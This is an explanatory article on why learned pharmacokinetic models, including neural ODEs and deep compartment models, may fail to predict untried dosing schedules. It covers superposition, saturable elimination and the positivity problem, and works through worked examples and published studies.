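# Predicting untried dosing schedules with learned drug models

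## How drug levels follow from a dosing schedule, and why data alone cannot predict an untried one

A dosing schedule, or regimen, specifies how much of a drug a patient takes and when. Two schedules that deliver the same weekly amount can produce different blood levels, benefits and side effects. Trials compare only a few of the possible schedules, so doctors, drug companies and regulators often turn to mathematical models for the rest. Pharmacologists based the older models on what they knew about how the body handles drugs. Many newer ones contain neural networks, flexible functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes until the output matches patient data. In their review *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics*, Xu, Ruan and Jiang (2026) date the rapid growth of the newer models to after 2021.

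Suppose a modeller fits a model to patients on one dosing schedule, then uses it to predict the effects of a schedule that none of them received. The patients' records contain no case against which to check the prediction. Whether the prediction deserves trust depends on what the model assumes about doses and time, and on whether the drug behaves that way.

### From dose to concentration

Pharmacokinetics is the study of how a drug's concentration in the body changes after dosing, and pharmacodynamics is the study of how the drug's effect depends on that concentration. Suppose a nurse injects 100 mg of a drug into a vein, and a blood sample taken immediately afterwards contains 2 mg of the drug per litre of plasma, the liquid part of the blood.

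The volume of distribution is the amount of drug in the body divided by its concentration in plasma. StatPearls' *Volume of Distribution* (2026) defines it as a constant of proportionality. Here it is 100 divided by 2, or 50 litres, which does not correspond to a real space in the body. An adult has only a few litres of plasma, so this large figure means that most of the drug has moved from the blood into other tissues.

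Clearance is the volume of plasma that the body frees of drug in a given time. Clearance multiplied by concentration gives the rate of elimination in milligrams per hour. The half-life is the time in which the concentration falls by half, and it equals 0.693 × volume / clearance. If the imaginary drug has a half-life of 12 hours, its clearance must be about 2.9 litres an hour.

Exposure is the area under the curve of concentration against time (AUC), which measures the body's total exposure to the drug. For an injection, it equals the dose divided by the clearance, so 100 mg gives about 34.6 mg·h/L. For a tablet, the dose must first be multiplied by the bioavailability, which is the fraction of the drug that reaches the bloodstream.

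### The models

A compartment model treats the body as a few connected volumes. Drug moves between these volumes and eventually leaves them. The simplest model has one volume, V, in which the concentration C falls at a rate proportional to itself: dC/dt = −kC, where k is clearance divided by V. After a single injected dose D, the concentration decays exponentially: C(t) = (D/V) e^(−kt). Many drugs need a second volume for tissue that takes up drug from the blood and releases it back. Their concentrations fall quickly at first and slowly later. Janssen, Leebeek and colleagues (2022), in *Deep compartment models*, describe a clotting protein with four parameters: a clearance, two volumes, and the flow between them.

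A population model is a compartment model fitted to many patients at once, with parameters that vary from one patient to the next. Modelers often write a patient's clearance as the typical value for someone of that age and weight, multiplied by exp(η), where η is a random deviation with mean zero. The statistical program estimates the typical values and the spread of η together. It separates this spread from the part of each measurement that the model leaves unexplained, which *Pharmacokinetic pharmacodynamic modeling of analgesics and sedatives in children* attributes to measurement noise or a wrong model. The method works even with only a few blood samples per patient, because the estimates draw on data from all the patients.

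Bayesian estimation applies a fitted population model to one new patient. Suppose the model predicts 2 mg/L just before the next dose and the laboratory measures 3 mg/L. Either this patient clears the drug slowly or the measurement is off. The usual procedure picks the η, the patient's deviation from the typical parameter value, that minimises (measured − predicted)²/σ² + η²/ω², where σ is the typical size of the unexplained scatter and ω is the spread between patients. The first term grows as the fit worsens and the second grows as the patient becomes less typical, so the estimate falls between the typical value and the one that best fits the measurement. According to Xu and colleagues, most commercial software for adjusting doses to blood levels works this way. The procedure changes the patient's parameters but not the equations, so it cannot correct an equation that is wrong for the new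 schedule.

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) also assumes that the present state of the body determines how fast that state changes, but it replaces the compartment model's formula, −kC, with a neural network. A solver starts from the first dose, uses the network to calculate the rate of change, takes a small step forward in time, and repeats. Training compares the resulting curve with the measured concentrations and adjusts the network. Hybrid models fall between neural ODEs and classical models, with some equations fixed by pharmacology and the rest learned by the computer. Janssen and colleagues use a network only to turn a patient's characteristics into clearances and volumes, and use a standard compartment model for the movement of the drug.

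Xu and colleagues conclude that a fixed mechanism consistently improves prediction outside the training data, but adds little to a well-tuned population model for patients like those in the training data. They also warn that several headline results rest on simulated patients. This matters because a researcher who simulates patients from a compartment equation and then builds the same equation into the model guarantees that the mechanism is correct for those patients.

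### Superposition

One property of the classical equations does most of the work when somebody changes the schedule. Take any compartment model in which each flow is proportional to the amount of drug in the compartment it leaves, with rate constants that stay fixed. Write x for the amounts in the compartments and u for the rate at which drug enters. The equations then have the form dx/dt = Ax + bu, where A and b contain only constants. Suppose that the input u₁ produces the amounts x₁, and another input u₂ produces x₂. Adding the two equations gives

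d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = A(x₁ + x₂) + b(u₁ + u₂),

so both inputs together produce the sum of the separate results. Scaling works in the same way: three times the input gives three times the amounts. And because A does not change with time, a dose on Thursday runs the same course as a dose on Monday, three days later.

Now let g(t) be the concentration at time t after a single dose of 1 mg. A dose of D₁ mg at time t₁ contributes D₁ g(t − t₁), and the total at any moment is the sum over all the doses so far:

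C(t) = D₁ g(t − t₁) + D₂ g(t − t₂) + D₃ g(t − t₃) + …

This is called superposition. *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* (Yousef, Yáñez and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for it, which apply regardless of the number of compartments. The doses must lie in a range where concentration is proportional to dose, absorption and average clearance must be the same in every dosing interval, and each dose must act independently of the others.

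Everything about the drug is now in g, and the schedule is only a list of amounts and times, so anyone who knows g can calculate the drug levels for any schedule. After a single dose, g is the measured curve divided by the dose. With repeated doses, g can be worked out one interval at a time. The first interval gives the beginning of g. This determines the second dose's contribution in the second interval, and subtracting that contribution leaves the next stretch of the first dose's curve, and so on. One schedule, measured closely enough from the first dose, is therefore sufficient to predict all the others, which is why some researchers build the rule into their neural networks.

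If a nurse injects 100 mg of the same imaginary drug, with its volume of 50 litres and half-life of 12 hours, every 12 hours, each injection adds 2 mg/L, and half of the drug present disappears before the next one. The first four peaks are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 mg/L, and later peaks approach 2 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 4 mg/L. At this plateau, called the steady state, the body eliminates 100 mg between injections, the same amount as each dose, and the level swings between a peak of 4 and a trough of 2 mg/L.

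Suppose the clinic prefers one injection a day and gives 200 mg every 24 hours. Each injection now adds 4 mg/L, and a quarter of the drug remains after a day, so the peak is 4 × (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 5.33 mg/L and the trough is 1.33 mg/L. The average is still 2.9 mg/L, because it equals the exposure from one dose divided by the interval, and both have doubled.

Superposition applies only to concentrations. Effects usually level off as the concentration rises. A common formula for this is E = C/(C₅₀ + C), where E is the effect as a fraction of its maximum and C₅₀ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect. If C₅₀ is 2 mg/L, the effect varies between 67% and 50% of its maximum on the twice-daily schedule, and between 73% and 40% on the once-daily schedule. The averages over time are nearly equal, at 58% and 57%. The hours near 40% might matter for a painkiller but might not for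 a drug whose benefit builds up slowly, and we cannot tell from the pharmacokinetics which case applies.

Hospital records often lack measurements from the first dose because they contain only patients who have been on a drug for months. At steady state, each measurement is a sum of contributions from many past doses, and different curves g can give the same sum. For example, a curve slightly higher than the true one for the first 12 hours after a dose, and lower by the same amount for the next 12, would produce identical levels under twice-daily dosing but different levels under once-daily dosing. Someone with complete once-daily measurements, however, can predict the levels from taking the same dose twice a day by adding a copy of the steady-state curve shifted by 12 hours. So even for a drug that obeys superposition perfectly, steady-state data determine the levels for some more frequent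 schedules, while predictions for less frequent ones depend on the form of the model. A one-compartment equation resolves the ambiguity because it allows only one shape for g.

### When the rule fails

Superposition most often fails because of saturable elimination. Liver enzymes break down many drugs, and the liver has a limited supply of these enzymes. The rate of elimination then follows Vmax × C / (Km + C), where C is the drug's concentration, Vmax is the maximum rate, and Km is the concentration at which elimination runs at half that rate. Far below Km, the rate is nearly proportional to C, so the drug looks linear. As C rises past Km, the rate levels off toward Vmax.

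At steady state elimination must match the dosing rate R, in milligrams per day. Setting R = Vmax × C / (Km + C) and solving for C gives

C = Km × R / (Vmax − R).

The epilepsy drug phenytoin is the standard example. Lecture notes from Mustansiriyah University (2025) give average values of 500 mg/day for Vmax and 4 mg/L for Km. On 300 mg a day, the steady-state level is 4 × 300 / 200 = 6 mg/L. On 400 mg a day, it is 4 × 400 / 100 = 16 mg/L. Raising the dose by a third nearly triples the level because clearance falls from 50 to 25 litres a day. At 500 mg a day there is no steady state, and on this formula the level keeps rising for as long as the patient takes that dose.

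A modeller who had seen only the patients on 300 mg, and who assumed a constant clearance, would have calculated 50 litres a day and predicted quite different levels:

| Daily dose (mg) | Constant clearance of 50 L/day (mg/L) | Saturable elimination (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 6 |
| 350 | 7 | 9.3 |
| 400 | 8 | 16 |
| 450 | 9 | 36 |

The therapeutic range of phenytoin is 10 to 20 mg/L, so the error makes a toxic dose look too small. Patients also differ in the dose at which levels start to rise steeply. NPS's *What is meant by non-linear pharmacokinetics?* gives the example of a patient with a Km of 5 mg/L and a Vmax of 450 mg/day, whose level is 10 mg/L on 300 mg a day, 20 mg/L on 360 mg and 40 mg/L on 400 mg.

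With saturable elimination, timing also affects the average concentration, even when the daily amount stays the same. The body clears drug less efficiently at the peak than at the trough, so large, widely spaced doses leave a higher average than small, frequent ones. The imaginary drug's average, by contrast, stayed at 2.9 mg/L. Saturable absorption has the opposite effect. Yousef and colleagues cite the cancer drug sorafenib, whose absorption saturates above 800 mg a day. Splitting the daily amount into three doses gave higher exposure than giving it in one or two.

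Some drugs change the enzymes themselves. Carbamazepine, another treatment for epilepsy, makes the body eliminate it faster. Yousef and colleagues describe a study in which people took repeated 200 mg doses. Their lowest daily levels fell for two weeks, until the concentration was only 53.9% of what a calculation without this effect predicted. The calculation was wrong because it assumed that A stays fixed. Data from only the first week would have ended while levels were still falling.

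Binding to a limited number of sites has a similar result. Vismodegib, a drug for a common skin cancer, binds to proteins in the blood, and the binding sites run short as doses accumulate. The unbound fraction was 2.4 times as high with continuous daily dosing as after a single dose. The body can eliminate only unbound drug, and clearance was 81% higher after repeated dosing. An antibody can likewise run out of binding sites when the molecule it is meant to block is scarce enough for the drug to occupy all of it.

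The patient may also change. *Vedolizumab Clearance as a Surrogate Marker for Remission in Inflammatory Bowel Disease* examines whether the clearance of vedolizumab, an antibody for bowel inflammation, indicates that the disease has subsided. If clearance changes with the disease, a patient who recovers on the drug will clear the tenth infusion differently from the first, partly because the earlier infusions worked. The schedule would then change the patient, and that change would affect the concentration, so no single curve g would describe the drug.

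### A schedule that nobody received

Two models in the table agree exactly at 300 mg a day, but at 400 mg one of them is wrong by a factor of two. If every patient in the data had taken 300 mg a day, and the clinic had recorded only their average levels, both models would fit equally well. Data from ten thousand more patients on the same dose would not help to choose between them.

If a neural network replaces the formula, there is no limit to the number of such models. Consider a neural ODE trained on the imaginary drug at steady state with twice-daily injections, where concentrations stay between 2 and 4 mg/L. Any network that returns −kC inside that band fits perfectly, whatever it returns outside. On the once-daily schedule, the concentration falls from 5.33 to 1.33 mg/L each day. It is above the band for about five hours and below it for about seven, so for half the day the prediction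 depends on rates of change that no measurement has constrained. This problem can't be detected from the training error or from a test on held-out patients on the same schedule.

Statisticians who study cause and effect have a name for what is missing. Positivity, as *A scoping review of studies using observational data to optimise dynamic treatment* states it, is the condition that every patient in the analysis has a probability above zero of receiving each treatment regimen of interest. In symbols, for a treatment a and patient characteristics l, the density f(a | l) must exceed zero for every a in question and practically every l. When the condition fails, the data do not determine the answer by themselves and an assumption has to supply the rest. (A separate trouble, that doctors choose doses to suit their patients, arises even when positivity holds.)

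Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, distinguish practical positivity violations, where a treatment is possible but absent from the data, from structural ones, where it cannot happen at all. An untried schedule is normally a practical violation. The missing data could come from a trial, but not from more records like the existing ones.

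Bao and Schomaker use data from children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda who took the drug efavirenz, and ask how the chance of treatment failure depends on the drug's concentration in the blood. Most of the data lay between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L. Children who clear the drug slowly may never have very low concentrations, and those who clear it quickly rarely reach high ones. An estimate of how often treatment would fail if every child were at 5 mg/L therefore has no support in the data for many of them. Bao and Schomaker's non-overlap ratio is the proportion of people for whom a given concentration falls outside the usual range for similar patients. *Determining Targets for Antiretroviral Drug Concentrations*, which draws on the same trial, notes that positivity always fails to some degree for continuous quantities.

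Bao and Schomaker address this by changing the question. Where a child could not realistically reach the target level, their method substitutes the nearest level that the data support. The resulting curve describes what would happen if doctors tried for the target and came as close as they could. This is sensible for efavirenz, but it doesn't help with a new schedule, because the nearest supported schedule is the old one and the method would return its already known outcome.

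The alternative is to keep the question and bring in outside knowledge. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach for data that lack a kind of patient rather than a schedule. The researchers took a trial in which people received text messages offering either a self-sampling kit for sexually transmitted infections or a walk-in test, and removed the women's data. Among the remaining 1,016 men, 53% of those offered the kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered the walk-in test. The researchers aimed to predict the difference for a simulated clinic where 57% of the patients were women, and they could check their answer using the women's results they had set aside.

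The combined model used a statistical model fitted to the men's data. For the women, it added two numbers, one that shifted how often they took a test in general and one that shifted the effect of the kit, each with a range of uncertainty. With accurate numbers, the combined model nearly reproduced the estimate from the full trial, but it overstated the benefit when their signs were reversed. Letting the men stand in for the women also overstated the benefit, because the kit worked better for men. The accurate numbers came from the full trial, which included the women, so the exercise shows that correct knowledge leads to correct answers but not where anyone would find that knowledge when the data are actually missing.

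Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) later measured how far extrapolation can go wrong without outside information. In *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, they simulated a trial of HIV treatment that admitted only people with CD4 counts, a measure of immune cells, of 300 or less, and estimated the average benefit in a population that also included people with higher counts. When the trend inside the trial continued above 300, ordinary extrapolation had an error of 1%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth 95% of the time. When the benefit instead stopped growing at 300 and shrank above 800, extrapolation overestimated the average benefit by 22%, and its intervals contained the truth only 7% of the time. Adding correct outside information reduced the error to 1% and raised coverage to 95%.

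In one variant, the researchers assumed almost no outside knowledge and allowed the trend above 300 to bend either way within a wide range. The estimate was still off by 23%, but the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time because they were more than twice as wide as before.

Zivich and colleagues show algebraically that plain extrapolation is the special case of their method in which the outside model is assumed to contribute exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Likewise, someone who runs a fitted network on a new dosing schedule and reports the output makes a strong assumption without stating it. A compartment model also relies on a strong assumption, but it is explicit, so a pharmacologist can test it on the drug.

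For the imaginary drug, the test could start with a single injection of 300 mg. The concentration should start at 6 mg/L and fall through every level that the once-daily schedule would reach. If it is always three times the concentration at the same time after a 100 mg injection, elimination does not saturate in that range. A drug that speeds its own elimination over two weeks could still pass this test, so the clinic would need to measure again at steady state. If superposition holds, the exposure over one dosing interval then equals the total exposure from a single dose.

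## Warfarin, fluorouracil and sunitinib: the dose as one more input, or as an amount added to the body

The simplest way to build a learned drug model is to treat the dose as one more column in the patient's record. The network receives the patient's age, sex, dose and a time, and predicts the drug concentration at that time. Janssen, Bennis and Mathôt (2022) built such a network for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in *Adoption of Machine Learning in Pharmacometrics*, using concentrations from real patients.

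The network did reasonably well within the range of its data, reproducing the rise in concentration as the body absorbed the drug and the early fall as the drug spread into the tissues. Janssen and colleagues then set the dose to zero, and the network still predicted warfarin in the blood. When they extended the curve beyond the times in the training data, the predicted exposure went up, although by then the body of a patient who has taken a single dose is only eliminating the drug.

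Fitting a straight line to two doses shows how such errors arise. Suppose patients given 90 mg of a drug averaged 9.5 mg/L a few hours later, and another group given 110 mg averaged 10.5 mg/L. The line through both points is C = 5 + 0.05 × dose, which predicts 5 mg/L at a dose of zero. If the true concentration is 0.1 mg/L per milligram, the averages should have been 9 and 11 mg/L. Errors of 0.5 mg/L at the tested doses have become an error of 5 mg/L at zero, and also at 200 mg, where the line predicts 15 mg/L instead of 20. A neural network is more flexible than a line and fits its data more closely, but it has no more information about untested doses.

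Janssen and colleagues concede that the zero-dose error is easy to patch. The modeller adds artificial patients who took no drug and have none in their blood, adds others who took their dose long ago, and retrains the network. This is called data augmentation, and it works here because the right answer for those patients is known. The network's response to a halved dose may still be as wrong as before, because the right answers for other doses are unknown. If a man in the data took 100 mg, an artificial copy of him on 50 mg needs a concentration, which is what the model was supposed to predict. The modeller could enter half the measured value, but that assumes concentration is proportional to dose. Anyone willing to assume this would do better to build it into the model, where it would hold at every dose and not just near the artificial examples.

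Repeated doses are also difficult for the warfarin network, which takes only one dose and one time. A prediction for a course of tablets has to be the sum of separate predictions for each tablet. Late in the course, most of the tablets will have been taken much earlier, so their contributions would come from the part of the curve where the network's output wrongly rises. Recurrent networks, which process doses and measurements in sequence, handle repeated dosing better, though they extrapolated poorly when Lu and colleagues tested them on new schedules. Other programs predict the total exposure or the best dose directly. Janssen and colleagues consider these harder to check because they produce no curve that a pharmacologist could examine for an impossible shape.

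Comparisons on familiar doses do not show any of this. Chow, Tolle and colleagues (1997), in *Application of neural networks to population pharmacokinetic data analysis*, trained networks on patients taking the antibiotic tobramycin. The inputs included the dose, the interval between doses, age, weight, sex and underlying illness. The networks' predictions resembled those of NONMEM, the standard program for fitting population models, and the two methods tended to err in the same direction on the same samples.

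Two years earlier, Brier and colleagues had compared a network with a population model for gentamicin, a related antibiotic. Janssen and colleagues report in their paper on deep compartment models that the network's predictions were less biased for peak levels between 2.5 and 6.0 mg/L. The population model was more accurate outside that range, where the network had no training examples. Its equations tie the peak to the dose and the patient's volume of distribution at any concentration, whereas the network had learned this relationship only within the range. The comparison tested unusual concentrations rather than an untried schedule, because a patient with a small volume of distribution can reach a high peak on an ordinary dose.

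### Taking the dose away from the network

The remedy is to give the network only the patient's characteristics, such as weight, age and blood group, as Janssen and colleagues do in their deep compartment model. Their network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units, and outputs the four parameters of a two-compartment model: clearance (CL), central volume (V₁), second volume (V₂) and the flow between the two compartments (Q). A final function keeps the outputs from going negative.

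With x₁ and x₂ for the amounts of drug in the two volumes, and u for the rate at which drug enters the blood, the equations are

dx₁/dt = u − (CL/V₁)x₁ − (Q/V₁)x₁ + (Q/V₂)x₂

dx₂/dt = (Q/V₁)x₁ − (Q/V₂)x₂,

and the concentration in the blood is x₁/V₁. Both amounts start at zero. When the solver reaches an injection, it switches u on for one minute, at a rate that delivers the whole dose, and then switches it off again. Training works as it does for a neural ODE: the program calculates, backwards through the solver, how a small change in each of the network's weights would have altered the error in the concentrations, and adjusts the weights accordingly. In this way the network learns to estimate clearances and volumes that nobody measured directly.

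The dose enters only through u. If u is zero throughout, both amounts and the predicted concentration stay at zero for every patient. The equations also satisfy superposition on every schedule. Both properties hold before training, when the weights are still random.

Setting the dose to zero is the easiest physiological test of a drug model, but a limited one. It takes a single run and needs no new data. The model should predict a drug level of zero for every patient, or the patient's own baseline level if the body also makes the substance. A model that fails has not learned what a dose does, and nobody should use it to compare doses. But a deep compartment model passes even with random weights, so passing is no evidence that its clearances and volumes are right. Passing also doesn't show that the equation suits the drug. A constant-clearance model of phenytoin passes, yet it predicts half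 the true level at 400 mg a day.

### Factor VIII

Janssen and colleagues tested their model on factor VIII, the clotting protein that people with haemophilia A lack. They first used a published population model to simulate 500 patients, each given a single injection, and trained the network on 20, 60 or 120 of them. A prediction counted as accurate if it fell within 0.05 international units (IU) per millilitre of the true level, or within 0.02 when the true level was below 0.15.

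With 120 training patients, 99.1% of the predictions for other patients were accurate when each patient had six blood samples, but only 28.9% were when each had a single sample at 24 hours. Many different curves pass through one point, and training often produced a nearly flat one with a very low clearance. Starting the network from typical values of the four parameters raised the 28.9% to 76.0%. The timing of the samples also mattered. Without those starting values, two samples at 8 and 30 hours gave better predictions (76.1%) than three at 4, 24 and 48 hours (65.3%). The patients were simulated with the same two-compartment equations that the model used, so a wrong equation cannot explain any of these errors.

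Real patients were much harder to predict. Janssen and colleagues trained the deep compartment model on 1,380 measurements from 110 surgical patients, then predicted 526 measurements from 62 patients in a separate trial, using only the patients' characteristics and doses. By the same standard of accuracy, the existing population model predicted 21.9% of the levels correctly and the deep compartment model 22.0%. Adding the level of von Willebrand factor, a protein that carries factor VIII in the blood, to the deep compartment model's inputs raised its accuracy to 23.1%. That figure is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the lead is slight. Speed may be a better argument for the method, since a training run took about 25 seconds and developing a population model by hand takes far longer.

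Of the factor VIII work, this trial comes closest to testing predictions on unfamiliar dosing. Some of its patients received doses calculated from their own pharmacokinetics, and doctors adjusted doses after daily measurements, so many schedules probably differed from those in training. But Janssen and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the patients whose schedules were new to the model.

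Two years later, some of the same researchers studied what the compartment equations do not determine. In *On inductive biases for the robust and interpretable prediction of drug concentrations*, Janssen, Bennis and colleagues (2024) simulated men with haemophilia A who each received 50 IU of factor VIII per kilogram and gave blood roughly 4, 24 and 48 hours later. They trained each type of model 100 times, with five runs on each of 20 random sets of patients. When the sets contained only 20 patients, 18% of the unconstrained deep compartment models had an error more than one and a half times the median of 14.6 IU/dL. The average error among these failed models was 44.4 IU/dL. With 60 patients per set, none of the unconstrained models failed in this way.

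More worryingly, a model could predict exactly zero at a dose of zero and match all three of a patient's measurements, yet still predict absurd levels between those measurements. For some patients, the unconstrained models predicted peaks as high as 1,340 IU/dL. An 80 kg man would receive 4,000 IU and has about 4 litres of plasma, so mixing the dose into his plasma gives around 100 IU/dL. A peak of 1,340 IU/dL would require a central volume of only 0.3 litres. No measurement contradicted the false peak because the first blood sample usually came hours after the injection, when the predicted level had already fallen.

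Janssen and colleagues tried three ways of ruling out such curves. First, they kept each parameter within preset limits, such as a clearance below 0.5 litres an hour. Second, they estimated one value of Q and one of V₂ for all patients, because few samples are taken early enough to show how these differ from person to person. Third, they gave each characteristic, or a chosen combination such as weight and height, its own small network that affected only selected parameters. With 20 training patients, the limits reduced the share of failures from 18% to 3%, and the shared values reduced it to zero. However, the simulated men did all have the same Q and V₂, which the researchers acknowledge may have favoured the shared values.

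The constraints also helped with real data from 69 patients with severe haemophilia A, who each had one injection and three blood samples. The design with separate small networks had the lowest average error, at 13.0 IU/dL, compared with 13.7 for the best population model and 14.8 for the unconstrained deep compartment model. These differences are small compared with the variation between test groups (standard deviations of about 2 to 3 IU/dL). A neural ODE, which also had to learn how the drug moves through the body, had the highest error, at 19.5 IU/dL, and produced unrealistic curves. Because each patient had only one injection, the comparison provides no evidence about repeated dosing.

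### Fluorouracil and sunitinib

Valderrama, Teplytska and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of model on two cancer drugs in *Comparing Scientific Machine Learning With Population Pharmacokinetic and Classical Machine Learning Approaches*. They had 549 blood levels of fluorouracil from 157 patients on continuous infusions, and 308 of sunitinib from 47 patients who took it by mouth. After excluding levels too low to measure and a few implausible values, they used 541 fluorouracil levels and 302 sunitinib levels.

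The ordinary machine learning methods included neural networks, support vector machines, and several methods that combine many decision trees, such as random forests and LightGBM. The population models used one compartment for fluorouracil and a more elaborate set of equations for sunitinib and the active substance that the body makes from it. The hybrid kept those equations and used a neural network, the encoder, to estimate how far each patient's parameters deviated from the typical values. (An earlier hybrid from the same group learned the absorption process instead.) Valderrama and colleagues repeatedly trained on 80% of the patients and tested on the rest, with these average absolute errors:

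| Method | Fluorouracil (mg/L) | Sunitinib (ng/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.23 | 18.4 |
| LightGBM | 0.23 | 16.8 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.23 | 19.3 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.23 | 20.8 |
| Population model (better of two fitting methods) | 0.21 | 9.5 |
| Hybrid | 0.04 | 12.6 |

For sunitinib, the ordinary methods had errors well above the population model's, and their inputs largely explain why. These were sex, age, weight, height, body surface area and the time since the last dose. In one of the two studies behind the data, patients gave blood on the second day of each treatment cycle and then about every two weeks, always before that day's dose and so about 24 hours after the previous one. But sunitinib accumulates. The published clearance of 33.9 litres an hour and central volume of 1,820 litres give it a half-life of about 37 hours, so after two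 weeks of daily doses its level is nearly three times what it was on the second day. The inputs for the two samples are the same, so no method could use them to tell the samples apart. The inputs also left out the size of the dose, so these models could not have responded to a change in it.

Valderrama and colleagues also added 1,000 patients simulated with the population model to each training set. The two-layer network's error fell from 20.8 to 16.6 ng/mL, while LightGBM's rose from 16.8 to 19.2 ng/mL. The simulated patients had the same inputs as the real ones, so adding them could not supply the missing dose history.

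The hybrid's equations did include the dosing history, and it performed better on sunitinib than all the ordinary methods but worse than the population model. Valderrama and colleagues attribute the gap with the population model to a small dataset and a large number of parameters. The hybrid's estimates also differed from the published ones: its central volume was 1,344 litres instead of 1,820, and its absorption rate was more than twice as high.

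The hybrid's error on fluorouracil was about a fifth of the population model's, but the comparison was not fair. As Valderrama and colleagues describe it, the encoder's inputs included the measured concentration itself, and the same encoder produced the predictions for the test patients. The steady-state level during an infusion is the infusion rate divided by the clearance. A typical dose of 4,000 mg over 24 hours is 167 mg an hour, which at a clearance of 212 litres an hour gives 0.79 mg/L. If a test patient's level was in fact 1.00 mg/L, an encoder that receives both the dose and this level can return a clearance of 167 litres an hour, and the equation will then give 1.00 mg/L.

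The population model had no measurements from the test patients, and its predictions were averages over 1,000 simulations. Bayesian estimation, like the hybrid, uses a patient's measured level, but it should then be tested on whether it predicts a later one. The hybrid's low error for fluorouracil shows that it can reproduce a level it has been given, but not whether it would predict an unknown level better than the population model. All the methods in the table except the hybrid performed about equally on this drug. The records did not include the activity of the main enzyme that breaks down fluorouracil, and the researchers think this information would probably have improved every model.

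None of these tests held out a dosing schedule from training. Valderrama and colleagues split the data by patient, so patients on the same regimen could appear in both the training and test sets. They write that extrapolation with ordinary machine learning is generally infeasible, and they leave testing their own hybrid on other regimens to future work.

*Scientific machine learning for predicting plasma concentrations in anti-cancer therapy* (Valderrama, Teplytska and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives some idea of what such a trial might find. The clinic measured fluorouracil 17 to 25 hours into the infusion, when the level depends on the infusion rate and the clearance but not on the volume of distribution, so the data contain no information about the volume. The researchers let one version of the hybrid learn the volume anyway and fixed it at 46.1 litres in another.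 The learned volume averaged 38.8 litres, with a standard deviation of 24.3 litres across repeated splits of the data. The error was nearly the same in both versions, at 0.034 mg/L with the learned volume and 0.038 mg/L with the fixed one. In 2024 the researchers counted the ability to learn a volume as an advantage of the hybrid, but in the 2025 version they describe the volume as mathematically non-identifiable and fix it.

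The volume makes no difference on the infusion schedule, but it would change the peak if a clinic gave 700 mg as a rapid injection. A volume of 46.1 litres would give a peak of 15 mg/L. Volumes one standard deviation below and above the learned average, 14.5 and 63.1 litres, would give peaks of 48 and 11 mg/L. With the same clearance, all three volumes fit the infusion data equally well.

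## Simulated drugs: how much of the equation can be learned before a new schedule fails

A clinic would have to give the rapid injection and measure the peak to find out which of the three fluorouracil volumes was right. With a simulated drug, a researcher can calculate the peak instead. The researcher picks a compartment model, invents a few hundred patients with different clearances and volumes, and calculates their concentrations on one schedule. The researcher then adds random measurement error and trains a network on the result. The same equations give the true concentration on every other schedule, so the researcher can calculate the network's exact error on an untried one.

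Researchers can also simulate patients when real patient data is confidential. Olsson and Torstensson (2025) did this in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Designing and Evaluating Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Models for Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Time Series*, because AstraZeneca, the drug company that advised the project, could not release real patient data.

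The drawback of a simulated drug, as with the simulated factor VIII patients, is that it follows whatever equation the researcher chose. A model for the antibiotic vancomycin explained 99.93% of the variation in exposure in its test set, but Xu and colleagues call this result circular because the test patients came from the same population model as the training patients. Failures in simulation are therefore more informative than successes. A method that fails on an ideal drug with clean data is unlikely to do better in a hospital.

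### Learning the whole rate of change

Bräm, Nahum and colleagues (2023), in *Low-dimensional neural ODEs and their application in pharmacokinetics*, left almost the whole equation to two small networks, f₁ and f₂:

dC/dt = f₁(C) + (D/V) f₂(t), with C(0) = D/V.

Pharmacology supplies only the starting concentration and the factor D/V in front of f₂. The network f₁ turns the concentration into a rate of change. The network f₂ depends on the time since the dose and is needed for drugs with a second compartment. After a single injection, the flow of drug from the tissues back into the blood is proportional to the dose and otherwise depends only on time, so f₂ multiplied by D/V can replace the second compartment.

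Bräm and colleagues tried this on a one-compartment drug with a volume of 2 and a rate constant of 0.1, in arbitrary units. After a dose of 1, the concentration starts at 0.5 and decays. The networks fitted these data, but they predicted that the concentration would fall below zero after a dose of 20.

A dose of 20 starts at a concentration of 10, far above anything in the training data. These networks consist of straight segments, so beyond its last bend f₁ continues in a straight line whose slope has not been checked against any measurement. Data from a single dose also can't determine how much each network should contribute to the rate of change. Suppose f₁ returns −0.1C + 0.01, while the second term contributes −0.01 at a dose of 1. The two errors cancel, so the fit is perfect. At a dose of 20, f₁ still adds 0.01, but the second term is twenty times as large, at −0.2, so the rate of change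 becomes −0.1C − 0.19. This is still negative when the concentration reaches zero, so the predicted concentration keeps falling towards −1.9.

Training on doses of 1 and 50 solved the problem, because constant errors like these cannot cancel at both doses unless both errors are zero. The larger dose also starts at a concentration of 25 and falls through all the levels that the smaller doses reach. With this training, the predictions for doses of 5, 10, 20 and 35 closely matched the true curves.

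To see what a neural ODE has learned, Bräm and colleagues plot the rate of change against the concentration. For a one-compartment drug, this gives a straight line through the origin with a slope of −k. With a second compartment, the curve is steep at high concentrations, while the drug spreads into the tissues, and flatter at low ones. Saturable elimination would make the curve level off as the concentration rises. The modeller plots the trained network's output on the same axes and checks whether its shape is plausible.

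The plot can show errors that are not visible in the concentration curve. In one test, with one noisy measurement at each of five times, the neural ODE had a mean squared error of 0.00001, compared with 0.0008 for the true equation. Its error was lower because it had also fitted the measurement noise, and the plot showed rates of change that are impossible for a one-compartment drug. Training on several measurements at each time largely fixed this overfitting.

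The modeller can also use the plot to judge a new schedule, by marking the concentrations that the training data cover and those that the new schedule is expected to reach. For the imaginary drug, the once-daily peak and trough would both lie outside the range of the twice-daily data.

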